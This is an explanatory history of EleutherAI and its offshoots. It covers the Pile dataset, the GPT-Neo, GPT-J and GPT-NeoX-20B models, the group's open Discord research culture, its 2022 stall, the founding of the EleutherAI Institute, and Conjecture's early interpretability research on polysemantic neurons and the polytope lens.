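# EleutherAI and the AI safety and interpretability groups that grew out of it

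## How volunteers built an open GPT-3, 2020 to early 2022

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that builds, releases and studies language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, started by a few volunteers who wanted a public version of GPT-3, a model OpenAI had just announced. EleutherAI now lists 15 full- and part-time staff, a dozen or so regular volunteers and over 200 papers, and it still runs its projects mainly from a public Discord server.

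EleutherAI matters to AI safety partly because its volunteers published models, the text they had trained them on and software for testing them. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, is hard to study without access to the models. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, need the model itself, and in 2020 the companies with the largest models kept them private. Some of EleutherAI's volunteers then founded safety organisations or joined frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The groups below grew out of EleutherAI directly or through Conjecture, a company that one of EleutherAI's founders started in 2022.

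| Date | Group | Tie to EleutherAI | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | EleutherAI | Volunteers on a Discord server | Open language models, data and tools |
| March 2022 | Conjecture | Connor Leahy, an EleutherAI founder, launched it with two co-founders | Alignment research, run as a company |
| Spring 2022 | CarperAI | Began as a lab inside EleutherAI | Open tools for training models on human preferences |
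| Early 2023 | EleutherAI Institute | The server's core incorporated as a non-profit | Interpretability, evaluation, open models |
| 2023 | Apollo Research | A co-founder had worked at Conjecture | Interpretability, tests for deceptive behaviour |
| 2023 | ControlAI | Its founder had worked at Conjecture | Campaigning on AI policy |

### GPT-3 and the Discord server

A language model estimates what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model's parameters are numbers that determine the probability of each possible next token, given the tokens so far. During training, software runs the model over a large collection of text, the training data, and after each batch adjusts every parameter slightly so that the tokens that actually came next would have received higher probabilities. Anyone who has the trained parameters,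 usually called the weights, can run the model, alter it and examine its internal computations. Customers who can reach the model only through a company's servers can do little more than send text and read the replies.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI let outsiders use it only through its servers, and they had to apply for access. Shivanshu Purohit, who later worked on EleutherAI's largest model, was still waiting for access when he heard that a Discord group planned to copy GPT-3.

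EleutherAI (2021) described that group's first year in a retrospective. On a server belonging to the programmer Shawn Presser, a member who had built large models posted about a paper that seemed to make even larger ones feasible. Another member answered, "this but unironically". The enthusiasts soon filled Presser's channels with the subject and moved to their own server. They called it LibreAI, then within weeks renamed it EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty. Its founders were Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao. They did not expect to get very far, but it was the middle of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

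According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and the group was concerned with AI safety from its inception. The claim about safety needs some care because it comes from members looking back. The 2021 retrospective opens by calling the effort a "little hobby project" and only near its end calls safety research a primary motivation from the start. Purohit wrote that he first thought seriously about AI safety after joining. Probably some of the founders brought the concern with them and many newcomers picked it up on the server.

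### The Pile

To train a copy of GPT-3, the volunteers needed training data like GPT-3's. OpenAI had described that data only in outline and had not released it. Most large models of the time were trained chiefly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. After looking at what an average page in the archive contained, the group decided to assemble its own collection. In the last days of 2020 it finished the Pile, which held 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources.

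*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) argued for mixing sources on the basis of earlier findings that varied data helps a model generalise and that a model can learn a new domain from a fairly small amount of text in it. A collection with some law, medicine and program code should therefore produce a more widely capable model than the same quantity of web pages. Fourteen of the 22 datasets were new. According to EleutherAI's *Datasheet for the Pile*, the volunteers scraped and cleaned some datasets themselves, got others from their owners, and copied others from scrapes that third parties had put online. Books3, one of these third-party scrapes, was a copy of a private book-sharing site and later led to copyright disputes.

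Gao and colleagues followed OpenAI in giving better sources extra weight. One pass over the Pile includes English Wikipedia three times, the medical papers of PubMed Central twice and the filtered web pages once. This weighting raises the Pile's effective size from 825 GiB of raw text to 1,254 GiB. The weighted shares, grouped by kind of text, are as follows.

| Kind of text | Datasets | Share of the weighted Pile |
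|---|---|---|
| Research, law and patents | PubMed Central, ArXiv preprints, US court opinions (FreeLaw), US patent backgrounds, PubMed abstracts, PhilPapers, NIH grant abstracts | 36.9% |
| Web pages | Filtered Common Crawl (Pile-CC), OpenWebText2, English Wikipedia | 29.7% |
| Books | Books3, Project Gutenberg, BookCorpus2 | 15.0% |
| Code, questions and maths | GitHub, Stack Exchange, DeepMind Mathematics | 14.0% |
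| Speech, chat and mail | OpenSubtitles, Ubuntu chat logs, EuroParl, Hacker News, YouTube subtitles, Enron emails | 4.5% |

For OpenWebText2, the volunteers kept web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, treating the votes as a sign of quality. For the Common Crawl portion, they extracted the text from the original HTML themselves because the archive's ready-made plain text was worse.

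Did the variety help? Gao and colleagues trained three models of identical design, each with 1.3 billion parameters and each on about 40 GB of text: one on the Pile, one on raw Common Crawl, and one on CC-100, a heavily filtered version of Common Crawl. They scored the results in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of a text if it used its own predictions as the code, so that lower is better. Ordinary training loss, ℓ, counts per token and in natural logarithms, and the conversion is

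bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × ℓ ÷ ln 2,

which allows a fair comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently. On held-out text from the Pile, the Pile model scored 0.94, the raw Common Crawl model 1.13 and the CC-100 model 1.33.

The Pile model had an advantage on that test, since the test text came from the same 22 sources as its training text. Its lead was smaller on outside tests. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, it did about as well as the CC-100 model, with 50.1% right against 49.7%. It did clearly better on WikiText, but WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles and the Pile weights Wikipedia heavily. The researchers removed overlapping passages, but the style remains. The experiment does support the conclusion that the Pile's variety helped a lot on code, mathematics and academic prose without hurting performance on ordinary English.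 Surprisingly, raw Common Crawl beat the filtered version on the Pile. Gao and colleagues suspected that the CC-100 filter, which kept pages resembling Wikipedia, had removed most of the variety along with the low-quality text.

They also wanted to know which kinds of text GPT-3 had missed. A plain comparison of its scores would mislead, because some text is harder to predict for any model. So they used their own small Pile-trained model as a gauge of difficulty, and took OpenWebText2, which resembles GPT-3's training data, as the zero point. For each dataset they worked out how much worse GPT-3 did on it than on OpenWebText2, then subtracted the same gap for the small model. With the scores they published, the calculation for ArXiv preprints runs:

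(0.770 − 0.624) − (0.795 − 0.994) = 0.146 + 0.199 = 0.345 bits per byte.

The same calculation gives about 0.001 for Books3, as expected, because GPT-3 had trained on plenty of books. GPT-3 was comparatively weak on research papers, court opinions, patents, code and mathematics. The measure is rough, because a small model and a very large one may do relatively worse on different texts for reasons unrelated to their training data. GPT-3 also did better than the method predicted on some datasets, and Gao and colleagues could only guess why.

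Because OpenAI charged for each query, EleutherAI's researchers ran GPT-3 on only a tenth of most of the test sets. They also had to guess the sizes of the four models OpenAI sold, which it had not published. The Pile paper gave guesses of 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. A year later the researchers had revised the guesses for the three smaller models to 0.35, 1.3 and 6.7 billion.

### GPT-Neo and GPT-J on donated chips

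Leahy still had a generous allowance of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, from an earlier attempt to reproduce GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model. The allowance came from TPU Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends the chips to researchers. But to use TPUs at that scale, the volunteers had to write in TensorFlow with an obscure add-on called Mesh TensorFlow, which splits a model across many chips. The documentation was poor, and Black complained on the server that two functions with nearly the same name did different things. The code also crashed for reasons that took days to find.

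By early 2021 the group had trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on the Pile. The members thought of them as practice for something a hundred times the size and mostly forgot about them, leaving the weights on their hard drives for months. They published the weights on 21 March 2021, expecting little interest in such small models, but *Wired* ran an article and downloads from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, passed 100,000.

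While the group's main project lacked chips, Ben Wang wrote a new and much simpler codebase for the spare TPUs in JAX, a newer Google library. He and Aran Komatsuzaki then trained GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, on the Pile. Wang announced it in June 2021 as roughly equal to GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version and to Curie, one of the models OpenAI sold. Later measurements in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) support his claim. GPT-J scored 68.3% on LAMBADA against Curie's 69.3%, 34.0% on a set of hard school science questions against 33.4%, and 17.0% on trivia questions against 19.6%.

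| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Who gave the computing power | Largest comparable open model before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Google (TPU Research Cloud) | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google (TPU Research Cloud) | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave | Meta's FairSeq model, 13 billion |

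"Comparable" means English models that, like GPT-3, generate text one token at a time. Phang and colleagues claim that each of EleutherAI's models was the largest such public model when it appeared. This is true of GPT-Neo only if one counts its 2.7-billion-parameter version. Megatron-11B, with 11 billion parameters, was already public, but Phang and colleagues leave it out because it did worse than much smaller models. Black and colleagues could not get its published code to run.

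### GPT-NeoX-20B

The group had been waiting for hardware to train a model on GPT-3's scale. At the start of January 2021, Stella Biderman, a mathematician who had joined in the first summer, announced on the server that CoreWeave would supply enough GPUs, the chips on which most AI training runs. CoreWeave was a cloud company that rented them out. In return, the group would thank the company prominently, try to produce a compressed version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other. Then a global GPU shortage set in, and for most of 2021 the volunteers had code that could handle 175 billion parameters but no hardware to run it on.

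CoreWeave's cluster was ready late that year, with 96 GPUs in twelve servers. That was enough to train a model of 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The group never trained a model as large as GPT-3.

A model with 20 billion parameters would not fit on one GPU along with the extra data that training keeps in memory, so Black and colleagues divided it. They cut its 44 layers into four consecutive blocks and split the matrices in each block between two GPUs. Each copy of the model filled the eight GPUs of one server, which kept the heaviest traffic inside that server. Twelve servers trained twelve copies on different text and combined their updates over InfiniBand, a fast network that none of the volunteers had used at this scale. They spent two weeks getting it to run at an acceptable speed.

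EleutherAI's second retrospective, published in 2023, describes the training run. The group wanted to keep every checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one moment of its training, so that researchers could later study how the model had developed, but they had not reserved enough disk space. Rather than stop the run, they planned to move old checkpoints to other storage by hand. They forgot more than once, and each time the disk filled up and the run crashed. They had also left the live training charts public without telling anyone, to see who would notice, and an anonymous user of the message board 4chan noticed first. Training took 1,830 hours, or about 76 days.

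One mistake went into the model itself. Each layer of a GPT-style model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. GPT-3 runs them one after the other. The EleutherAI models run them side by side and add up the results, which in Wang's GPT-J code had made training about 15% faster. Both parts were supposed to read the same rescaled copy of the layer's input x:

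x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₁(x)),

where LN is the rescaling step, known as layer normalisation. Because of an oversight in the code, the feed-forward part got a separately learned rescaling, LN₂(x). By the time anyone noticed, it was too late to start again. Small-scale tests suggested that the slip made no difference to performance, and Black and colleagues reported it anyway.

When EleutherAI first announced GPT-NeoX-20B, at the beginning of February 2022, it wrote that the model did worse than the 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model on standard language tests. A bug in the code that merged the model's pieces into one file had lowered its scores. In the corrected results, GPT-NeoX-20B beat the FairSeq model on 22 of 32 evaluations, lost on four and tied within the margin of error on six. It also improved more when Black and colleagues put five solved examples in front of each question, with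 its average score rising by 0.060 and the FairSeq model's by 0.018.

GPT-NeoX-20B was weaker than the largest GPT-3 on knowledge, answering 25.9% of trivia questions correctly to GPT-3's 40.9%, but better at subtracting two-digit numbers, 68% to 58%. Some of that arithmetic skill may be recall. Other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on the sums whose numbers appeared most often in the Pile, and Black and colleagues saw no reason to think their model was different.

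For the first week, people could try the model only through a commercial service that CoreWeave ran with Anlatan. EleutherAI published the weights on 9 February 2022, together with a draft of the paper. The paper promised checkpoints from every thousandth step, but a year later the group had received no serious requests for them.

By the end of 2022, the largest open model had matched GPT-3's size, and GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth largest. All these models are small by 2026 standards. The largest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, now have around a trillion parameters, about fifty times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B.

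### Did the 20B model follow the Chinchilla rule by accident?

In March 2022, a few weeks after the release, DeepMind researchers reported that, for a fixed computing budget, a model performs best when trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The finding changed how laboratories planned their training runs. It is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained to test it. Most large models of the time had been trained on far too little data for their size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter.

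According to EleutherAI's 2023 retrospective, the group had planned to train GPT-NeoX-20B for one pass over the Pile, about 300 billion tokens. The loss was still falling, so they continued into a second pass and stopped in late January 2022 "after 400B tokens". That came to 20 tokens for each of the model's 20 billion parameters, which EleutherAI claimed made it the first "chinchilla-optimal" model, "completely by happenstance".

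The numbers in the model's own paper do not give 400 billion. Black and colleagues report that each training step used 1,538 passages of 2,048 tokens, and that they trained for 150,000 steps:

1,538 × 2,048 = 3,149,824 tokens per step

3,149,824 × 150,000 ≈ 472 billion tokens

472 billion ÷ 20 billion parameters ≈ 23.6 tokens per parameter.

A run that stopped at 400 billion tokens would have ended near step 127,000. The paper's figure is more reliable because it comes from the run's settings, and the full configuration that Black and colleagues printed also lists 150,000 steps. The retrospective's figure looks like a round number recalled a year later.

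The paper's figure for the length of one pass may also be imprecise. Gao and colleagues counted 0.293 GPT-2 tokens per byte of the Pile, which puts the weighted Pile at about 395 billion tokens. GPT-NeoX-20B used a different tokenizer, with single tokens for long runs of spaces, so its count should be somewhat lower. On either figure, the model trained for more than one pass, as the paper reports.

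GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on 23.6 tokens per parameter, about 18% above the rule of 20. The rule is approximate, and GPT-3 had only 1.7, so the coincidence is real, though a little less close than EleutherAI presented it. Smaller models could exceed the rule by much more. If the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo saw even 300 billion tokens, it had over 100 per parameter. It is harder to settle whether GPT-NeoX-20B was the first model to land near the rule, since that depends on every other model of the period, and the retrospective offers no comparison.

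The rule covers only how to divide computing between the size of the model and the amount of text, so following it does not make the other training settings optimal. The group could not afford full-scale trial runs for most of those settings, so they relied on small experiments and OpenAI's published values. They set the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, by interpolating between the rates for two GPT-3 models. (The paper's text gives the rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, but the rate in the printed configuration is ten times higher. The configuration must be right, because it lists 0.97 × 10⁻⁵ as the final rate, which is supposed to be a tenth of the starting one.) Black and colleagues wrote that their settings were almost certainly no longer optimal for their model, "and potentially never were".

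## How research was run on an open Discord server, and why it stalled in 2022

The people who trained GPT-NeoX-20B did so in their spare time and organised the work on Discord. EleutherAI kept no membership list. Anyone could join the server, and people who took part could call themselves members. In October 2022, eight months after the model came out, Phang and colleagues described this way of working in a short paper and called it "science in the open". Many groups publish their code and results once a project is over, but EleutherAI also let strangers read about the planning and failures during a project and join in. By convention, project discussion took place in public channels unless there was a reason against it. The only private channels were a few for administration and moderation.

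Most developers of open models collaborate very little with outsiders before release, according to the summary of earlier research in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). The paper names EleutherAI among a handful of grassroots exceptions.

### From a chat message to a project

Nobody assigned projects. According to Phang and colleagues, a project usually began when a member started discussing a new paper, or a question that an existing project had left open, on the server. That member often ran the first experiments alone. If the idea attracted interest, others joined, and once they had a clear plan they could ask for a share of EleutherAI's donated computing power. The project might also get its own channel for technical details. Members outside the project read the channel like a newsletter, and some of them helped with a bug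 or shared what they knew. When the team finished, someone announced the result to the whole server.

The first steps could go quickly. In July 2021 OpenAI published image generators that could draw only the kinds of object found in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Six days later a member known as RiversHaveWings had combined them with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. The score steered the generator towards the user's caption. EleutherAI recalled in its 2023 retrospective that members could now turn text into images without first spending millions of dollars on training a model.

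Other projects outgrew the server. In January 2021 Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide began reproducing AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Their channel attracted biologists and chemists as well as programmers, and by June, according to EleutherAI's 2021 retrospective, the group was large enough to move to its own Discord server.

EleutherAI had no managers or formal members, and Phang and colleagues do not explain who decided which project got the GPUs when two needed the same ones.

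Almost all of this happened in writing, apart from some reading groups, some alignment discussions and a casual weekly voice chat. A video call excludes anyone who is asleep at the time and doesn't help people who join the project later. Anyone on the server could search the old messages, so newcomers could find out what a team had already tried before offering to help.

Phang and colleagues think that Discord also made people less guarded. Most of its users come to talk about video games, and the tone on EleutherAI's server was jokey. Members posted details of their code, guesses they could only half support, and failed experiments. Researchers seldom publish failures, so other groups waste time repeating them. One of the guesses concerned CLIP. Members had noticed that adding "3d render" to a caption improved the picture, and a member called jbuster suggested that "unreal engine", a video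 game engine, would probably look great. It did, apparently because many of the best-looking images in CLIP's training data mentioned the engine in their captions, and the trick spread through the channel.

Phang and colleagues credit openness with a large part of EleutherAI's success, but they offer anecdotes and no figures, and they were judging their own group. They also compare the group's work to open-source software such as Linux, where many people read the code and somebody spots the bug. The comparison fits EleutherAI's code better than its models. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI later funded the group, said in the Weights & Biases interview *Emad Mostaque* that ordinary open-source software can have thousands of contributors, while a team of two to ten people can build a whole model. Someone with a laptop can correct a line of code but cannot rerun a training run that takes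 96 GPUs. On that view, most of the people following a large model's training could only watch. Phang and colleagues more or less concede this when they write that many members never worked on a project. They see it as an advantage, because good discussion among those members attracted other researchers.

### What the openness cost

Phang and colleagues list three problems, the first of which is that volunteers drift away. People who were keen at the start of a project did less over time or handed in their part very late, and an organisation that pays nobody has little influence over them. They thought EleutherAI had been lucky to have famous projects that people wanted to be part of, but that in the long run it would need some way to reward good work.

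EleutherAI also had trouble getting credit for its ideas. Anyone could read the channels and publish an idea from them without mentioning EleutherAI, and a company or well-funded university group could often carry it out faster. The group tried to protect itself by publishing informal findings on its blog, and sometimes by citing its own tweets as proof of when it had an idea. Members were also slow to write papers. They built VQGAN-CLIP, their first system for making images from text, in spring 2021 but didn't write the paper until about a year later, when people all over the internet were already using the method.

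Phang and colleagues call the loss of credit an acceptable sacrifice. It probably was for a programmer who had a job elsewhere and did research for fun, but a doctoral student who needs publications might see it differently. Phang and colleagues do not discuss whether the risk of losing credit kept such people from posting their best ideas.

The last problem was that some information should not be public. The group thought hard before releasing a model, but it could not vet every chat message and relied on members to be careful. Leahy later took the opposite approach at Conjecture, where staff worked under rules for keeping dangerous results private.

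### BigScience, LAION and ML Collective

In an appendix, Phang and colleagues explain why they thought EleutherAI was the only major research lab working mainly in public, although other volunteer groups also called themselves open. The closest was BigScience, a research workshop that Hugging Face coordinated to train BLOOM, a multilingual language model about the size of GPT-3. It ran from May 2021 to July 2022 and, according to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023), brought together over 1,000 volunteer researchers. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that over 1,200 people registered and got access to its channels, and that they worked in 30 groups. BigScience held its discussions on the chat platform Slack, by invitation only, so outsiders could not read them, whereas an onlooker could follow EleutherAI's work for months without telling anyone.

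LAION, a volunteer group known for its huge sets of captioned images, had a public Discord server, but it also used private threads heavily and did much of its research on a second, private server until the work was ready to show. ML Collective was mainly a place to meet collaborators and learn to do research, and Phang and colleagues did not regard it as a lab.

They add that none of the three worked much on technical alignment. LAION released a detector for indecent images and BigScience chose a licence meant to limit harmful uses of its models, but these measures addressed present-day misuse, while EleutherAI's members also discussed how to keep control of much more capable systems. The comparison comes from one side, but the claims about Slack and the second server are concrete, and members of the other groups would have known if those claims were wrong.

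BigScience had a single product and a closing date, so its volunteers knew what the work was for and when it would end. EleutherAI had been working towards an open GPT-3 since its first week, but after it released GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, it had no comparable goal.

### The lull of April to July 2022

According to the 2023 retrospective, the months after that release were so quiet that members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. The group's leaders were leaving for other jobs. Leahy and Black had started Conjecture, and Louis Castricato, who had been working on training models from human preferences, set up CarperAI. Wang, who had written the code for GPT-J, went to OpenAI, and so did Gao. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members who knew how to generate images from text. Even Biderman, who would later revive the group, was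 busy with BigScience.

People came to the server to be near interesting work, so when the work moved elsewhere, some of them followed it, which gave the rest less reason to stay. During this period, EleutherAI as an organisation led almost nothing except the overdue paper on VQGAN-CLIP.

Members kept doing research, but other groups were organising it. In March 2023 EleutherAI counted 28 papers by its members over the previous 18 months, a period that includes the lull. BigScience had led one of the five papers EleutherAI highlighted, and EleutherAI described its own part in another, OpenFold, as minor. A count of papers would therefore not have shown the problem. The retrospective gives no figures for messages, active members or projects during the lull, so it is hard to tell how severe it was.

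Several leaders left in the spring, within months of one another, for jobs in the same field. Phang and colleagues, writing only a few months later, do not mention these departures. They describe only a smaller kind of attrition, in which individual volunteers lost interest in individual projects. Their paper was partly an invitation to other groups to work in public, which may explain its milder account.

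The departures may not fully explain the stall. By the end of 2022 other groups had released models as large as GPT-3, and EleutherAI's members felt that researchers no longer depended on them for access. They described this as a relief, because they could now study models and leave the training of large ones to others. But EleutherAI had recruited volunteers with the promise of an open GPT-3, so it had also lost its best way to attract them, and the retrospective does not say how much that contributed.

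### Two remedies for unpaid work

In the retrospective, Leahy and Biderman both attribute EleutherAI's problems to too much chaos and unpaid work. Leahy complained that volunteers did what interested them and nobody could make them do the boring jobs. A fair example is the disk that filled up during the training of GPT-NeoX-20B because people forgot to empty it. Biderman was more concerned with keeping people. EleutherAI taught its members skills that companies paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for, then asked them to use those skills for free, so the more they learned, the more income they gave up by staying.

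Leahy's farewell message, which EleutherAI published in March 2023, instead emphasized that AI was advancing rapidly, that the alignment problem was far from solved, and that he was "needed elsewhere". Both accounts can be true, but the retrospective came from people who had stayed, and it treats his departure mostly as a lesson about management.

They also chose different remedies. Leahy started a company with employees and kept part of its research private. Biderman had offers from companies that build language models, but she did not think it was right to stop working on open-source AI. She spent the summer of 2022 drawing up a plan to turn EleutherAI into a non-profit research institute. Although the group worked in public by default, she made the plan in private, as most organisations would when the jobs and money of named people were involved.

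Her first aim was to get people working on the server again. She thought they had come because they could watch and talk to researchers doing serious work, and that they would come back if there was work to watch. She opened a channel called #interpretability-over-time for Pythia, a set of models made for studying how language models change during training. She persuaded Komatsuzaki to use the server for a project on improving T5, an older Google language model, and Katherine Crowson to use it for her research on image generators. She also helped current and former contributors find money to work for EleutherAI part-time.

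Activity picked up in the second half of 2022. By the time of the retrospective, nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers, and the original channel had become so crowded that the group gave the subject its own section of the server. The retrospective credits both the new channels and the new money, but they arrived together, so their effects can't be separated.

EleutherAI depended heavily on Stability AI, which provided much of the money and had hired away the image researchers. Mostaque said in November 2022 that Stability provided "employment and benefits and equity" for communities such as EleutherAI that were turning into independent foundations. Active members could also apply to use its computing cluster, and a good proposal might get as many as 500 GPUs, more than five times the number that had trained GPT-NeoX-20B. Stability's commercial interest was in images,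 audio and video, which Mostaque thought would have more impact than large language models.

### The EleutherAI Institute

EleutherAI announced the institute at the start of March 2023. Biderman would run it with Curtis Huebner, who led alignment research, and Purohit, who led engineering. Leahy stepped down as an organiser but joined the board, along with Colin Raffel, a researcher at the University of North Carolina whom Biderman had met through BigScience. According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, the backers were Stability AI, Hugging Face, the GPU companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. In TechCrunch's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*, Biderman said a formal body could employ people full-time and take on longer projects than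 volunteers could manage. A non-profit seemed to her the obvious choice for a group that did open research. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that it also suited EleutherAI's image better than a company would. Kyle Wiggers, who covered the launch for TechCrunch, questioned whether a group with commercial backers like Stability AI and Hugging Face could be as independent as it claimed.

The announcement said that over twenty regular contributors were now working full-time on research. The Decoder took this to mean that twenty scientists worked for EleutherAI, but the announcement did not specify who paid them. Given what Mostaque had said about employment, some were probably on Stability's payroll. Biderman was a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton when she spoke to TechCrunch. EleutherAI's finances also suggest that it did not pay all of them. A registry page, Holdings' *Eleutherai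 Institute*, dates the institute's tax-exempt status to November 2023 and gives its annual revenue as $2.8 million. Split among twenty people, that would be $140,000 each, with nothing left for computing, taxes or other expenses.

EleutherAI promised to keep the server open and continue doing its research there, and it has. It says it does not distinguish strongly there between employees, volunteers and collaborators from other institutions. It has become a little stricter about who should speak, and now asks people who come to learn about AI research to mostly observe.

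The institute still had to compete for staff. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) put EleutherAI's annual budget at under $3 million, which by then included grants from the foundations Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network as well as from AI companies. Biderman said a prominent venture capitalist had offered to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its non-profit status, and that she had declined. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were hiring away its employees, whose pay tripled or quadrupled when they left.

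## Conjecture's founding and first research agenda, 2022

Leahy founded the company Conjecture in London with Black and Gabriel Alfour to address the problems with unpaid work. Alfour had run Marigold, a firm of over 30 people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos.

Accounts of when Conjecture was founded differ. The company announced itself on 8 April 2022. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Conjecture*, a review of its first eight months, that it had formed in March with three founders and five employees, and EleutherAI also gives March. But in February 2024 Conjecture celebrated two years since its first staff had gathered in a coworking space, and critics who looked into the company in 2023 dated it to late 2021, with a team of four. These dates are consistent if the founders began planning while GPT-NeoX-20B was still training and opened an office around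 the time they released it. Black announced the model on EleutherAI's server in early February 2022.

The investors included Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and Nat Friedman, who also backed the EleutherAI Institute a year later. Tezos founder Arthur Breitman, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also invested. The announcement did not state the amount raised. The 2023 critics estimated it at roughly $10 million for 2022, mostly from commercial investors.

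In the announcement, Conjecture (2022) also explained why it was not a charity. It argued that a company with products on the market could raise money quickly and still leave its researchers free to work on alignment. Appealing to more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported its mission and to promise researchers years of security. The founders kept complete control, but the plan depended on products that Conjecture had not yet built.

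It is hard to say how much of EleutherAI moved to Conjecture. The company's announcement described the founders and early staff as mostly "EleutherAI alumni and previously independent researchers like Adam Shimi". "Mostly" covers both groups together, so the EleutherAI alumni may not have been a majority. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI and Shimi did not, but the announcement named no other employees. By March 2023, when EleutherAI gave its account, Conjecture had 18 full-time staff.

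Conjecture's first agenda covered new ways of thinking about large language models, interpretability methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters, and the history and philosophy of alignment research. Conjecture wanted to study current models closely because it expected the first human-level AI to arrive soon and to come out of existing machine-learning methods. Its default was to disclose nothing, so it planned to review research internally before publishing it, mainly on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety.

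### Polysemantic neurons and the polytope lens

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. In many networks that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The interpretability team began with the problem that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If each neuron detected only one thing, researchers could explain a network neuron by neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in GPT-2 that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

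Researchers at Anthropic had proposed an explanation, which they called superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, so it assigns each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. With more directions than neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles, so features interfere. ReLU can remove the interference if it is small enough that a neuron's input stays below zero. Suppose one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If both are active, a later neuron for cars can pass its threshold while the neurons for cats and clocks stay off.

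Black and colleagues thought that directions also had a weakness as a way to describe what a network represents. In a purely linear network, doubling an activation (the list of numbers a model computes at one layer) doubles everything that follows and leaves its direction unchanged. With ReLU, a longer activation can switch later neurons on or off and so change what the network represents. When they scaled up a hidden activation for a photograph of a cougar, the classifier labeled it a cheetah.

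They therefore proposed describing a ReLU network by regions. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant (mathematicians call this an affine function). Take a layer of two neurons with inputs x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + 2h₂.

The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ cross and cut the plane into four regions, with a different formula for y in each.

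| Region | Neurons switched on | Code | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | Both | 11 | 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | h₁ only | 10 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | h₂ only | 01 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | Neither | 00 | 0 |

The input (0.4, 0.2) lies in region 01 and gives y = 0.4. Multiplying it by five gives (2, 1), which lies in region 11, where y = 4 rather than the 2 a linear function would give. The hidden layer's activation also changes direction, from (0, 0.2), which points entirely along the second neuron, to (2, 1), which points mostly along the first.

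The same thing happens in deep networks. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same on/off pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Once the pattern is fixed, every neuron's input is an affine function of the network's input, so each "on" or "off" is a linear inequality, and the points that satisfy a set of linear inequalities form a convex polytope. N ReLU neurons have at most 2^N patterns, which is why two neurons gave four regions.

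There are too many regions to inspect one at a time, so Black and colleagues labelled each polytope with its string of ones and zeros, which they called a spline code, and compared codes by Hamming distance, the number of places where they differ. Neighbouring polytopes differ in one neuron and so usually compute similar functions. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby polytopes that transform activations similarly.

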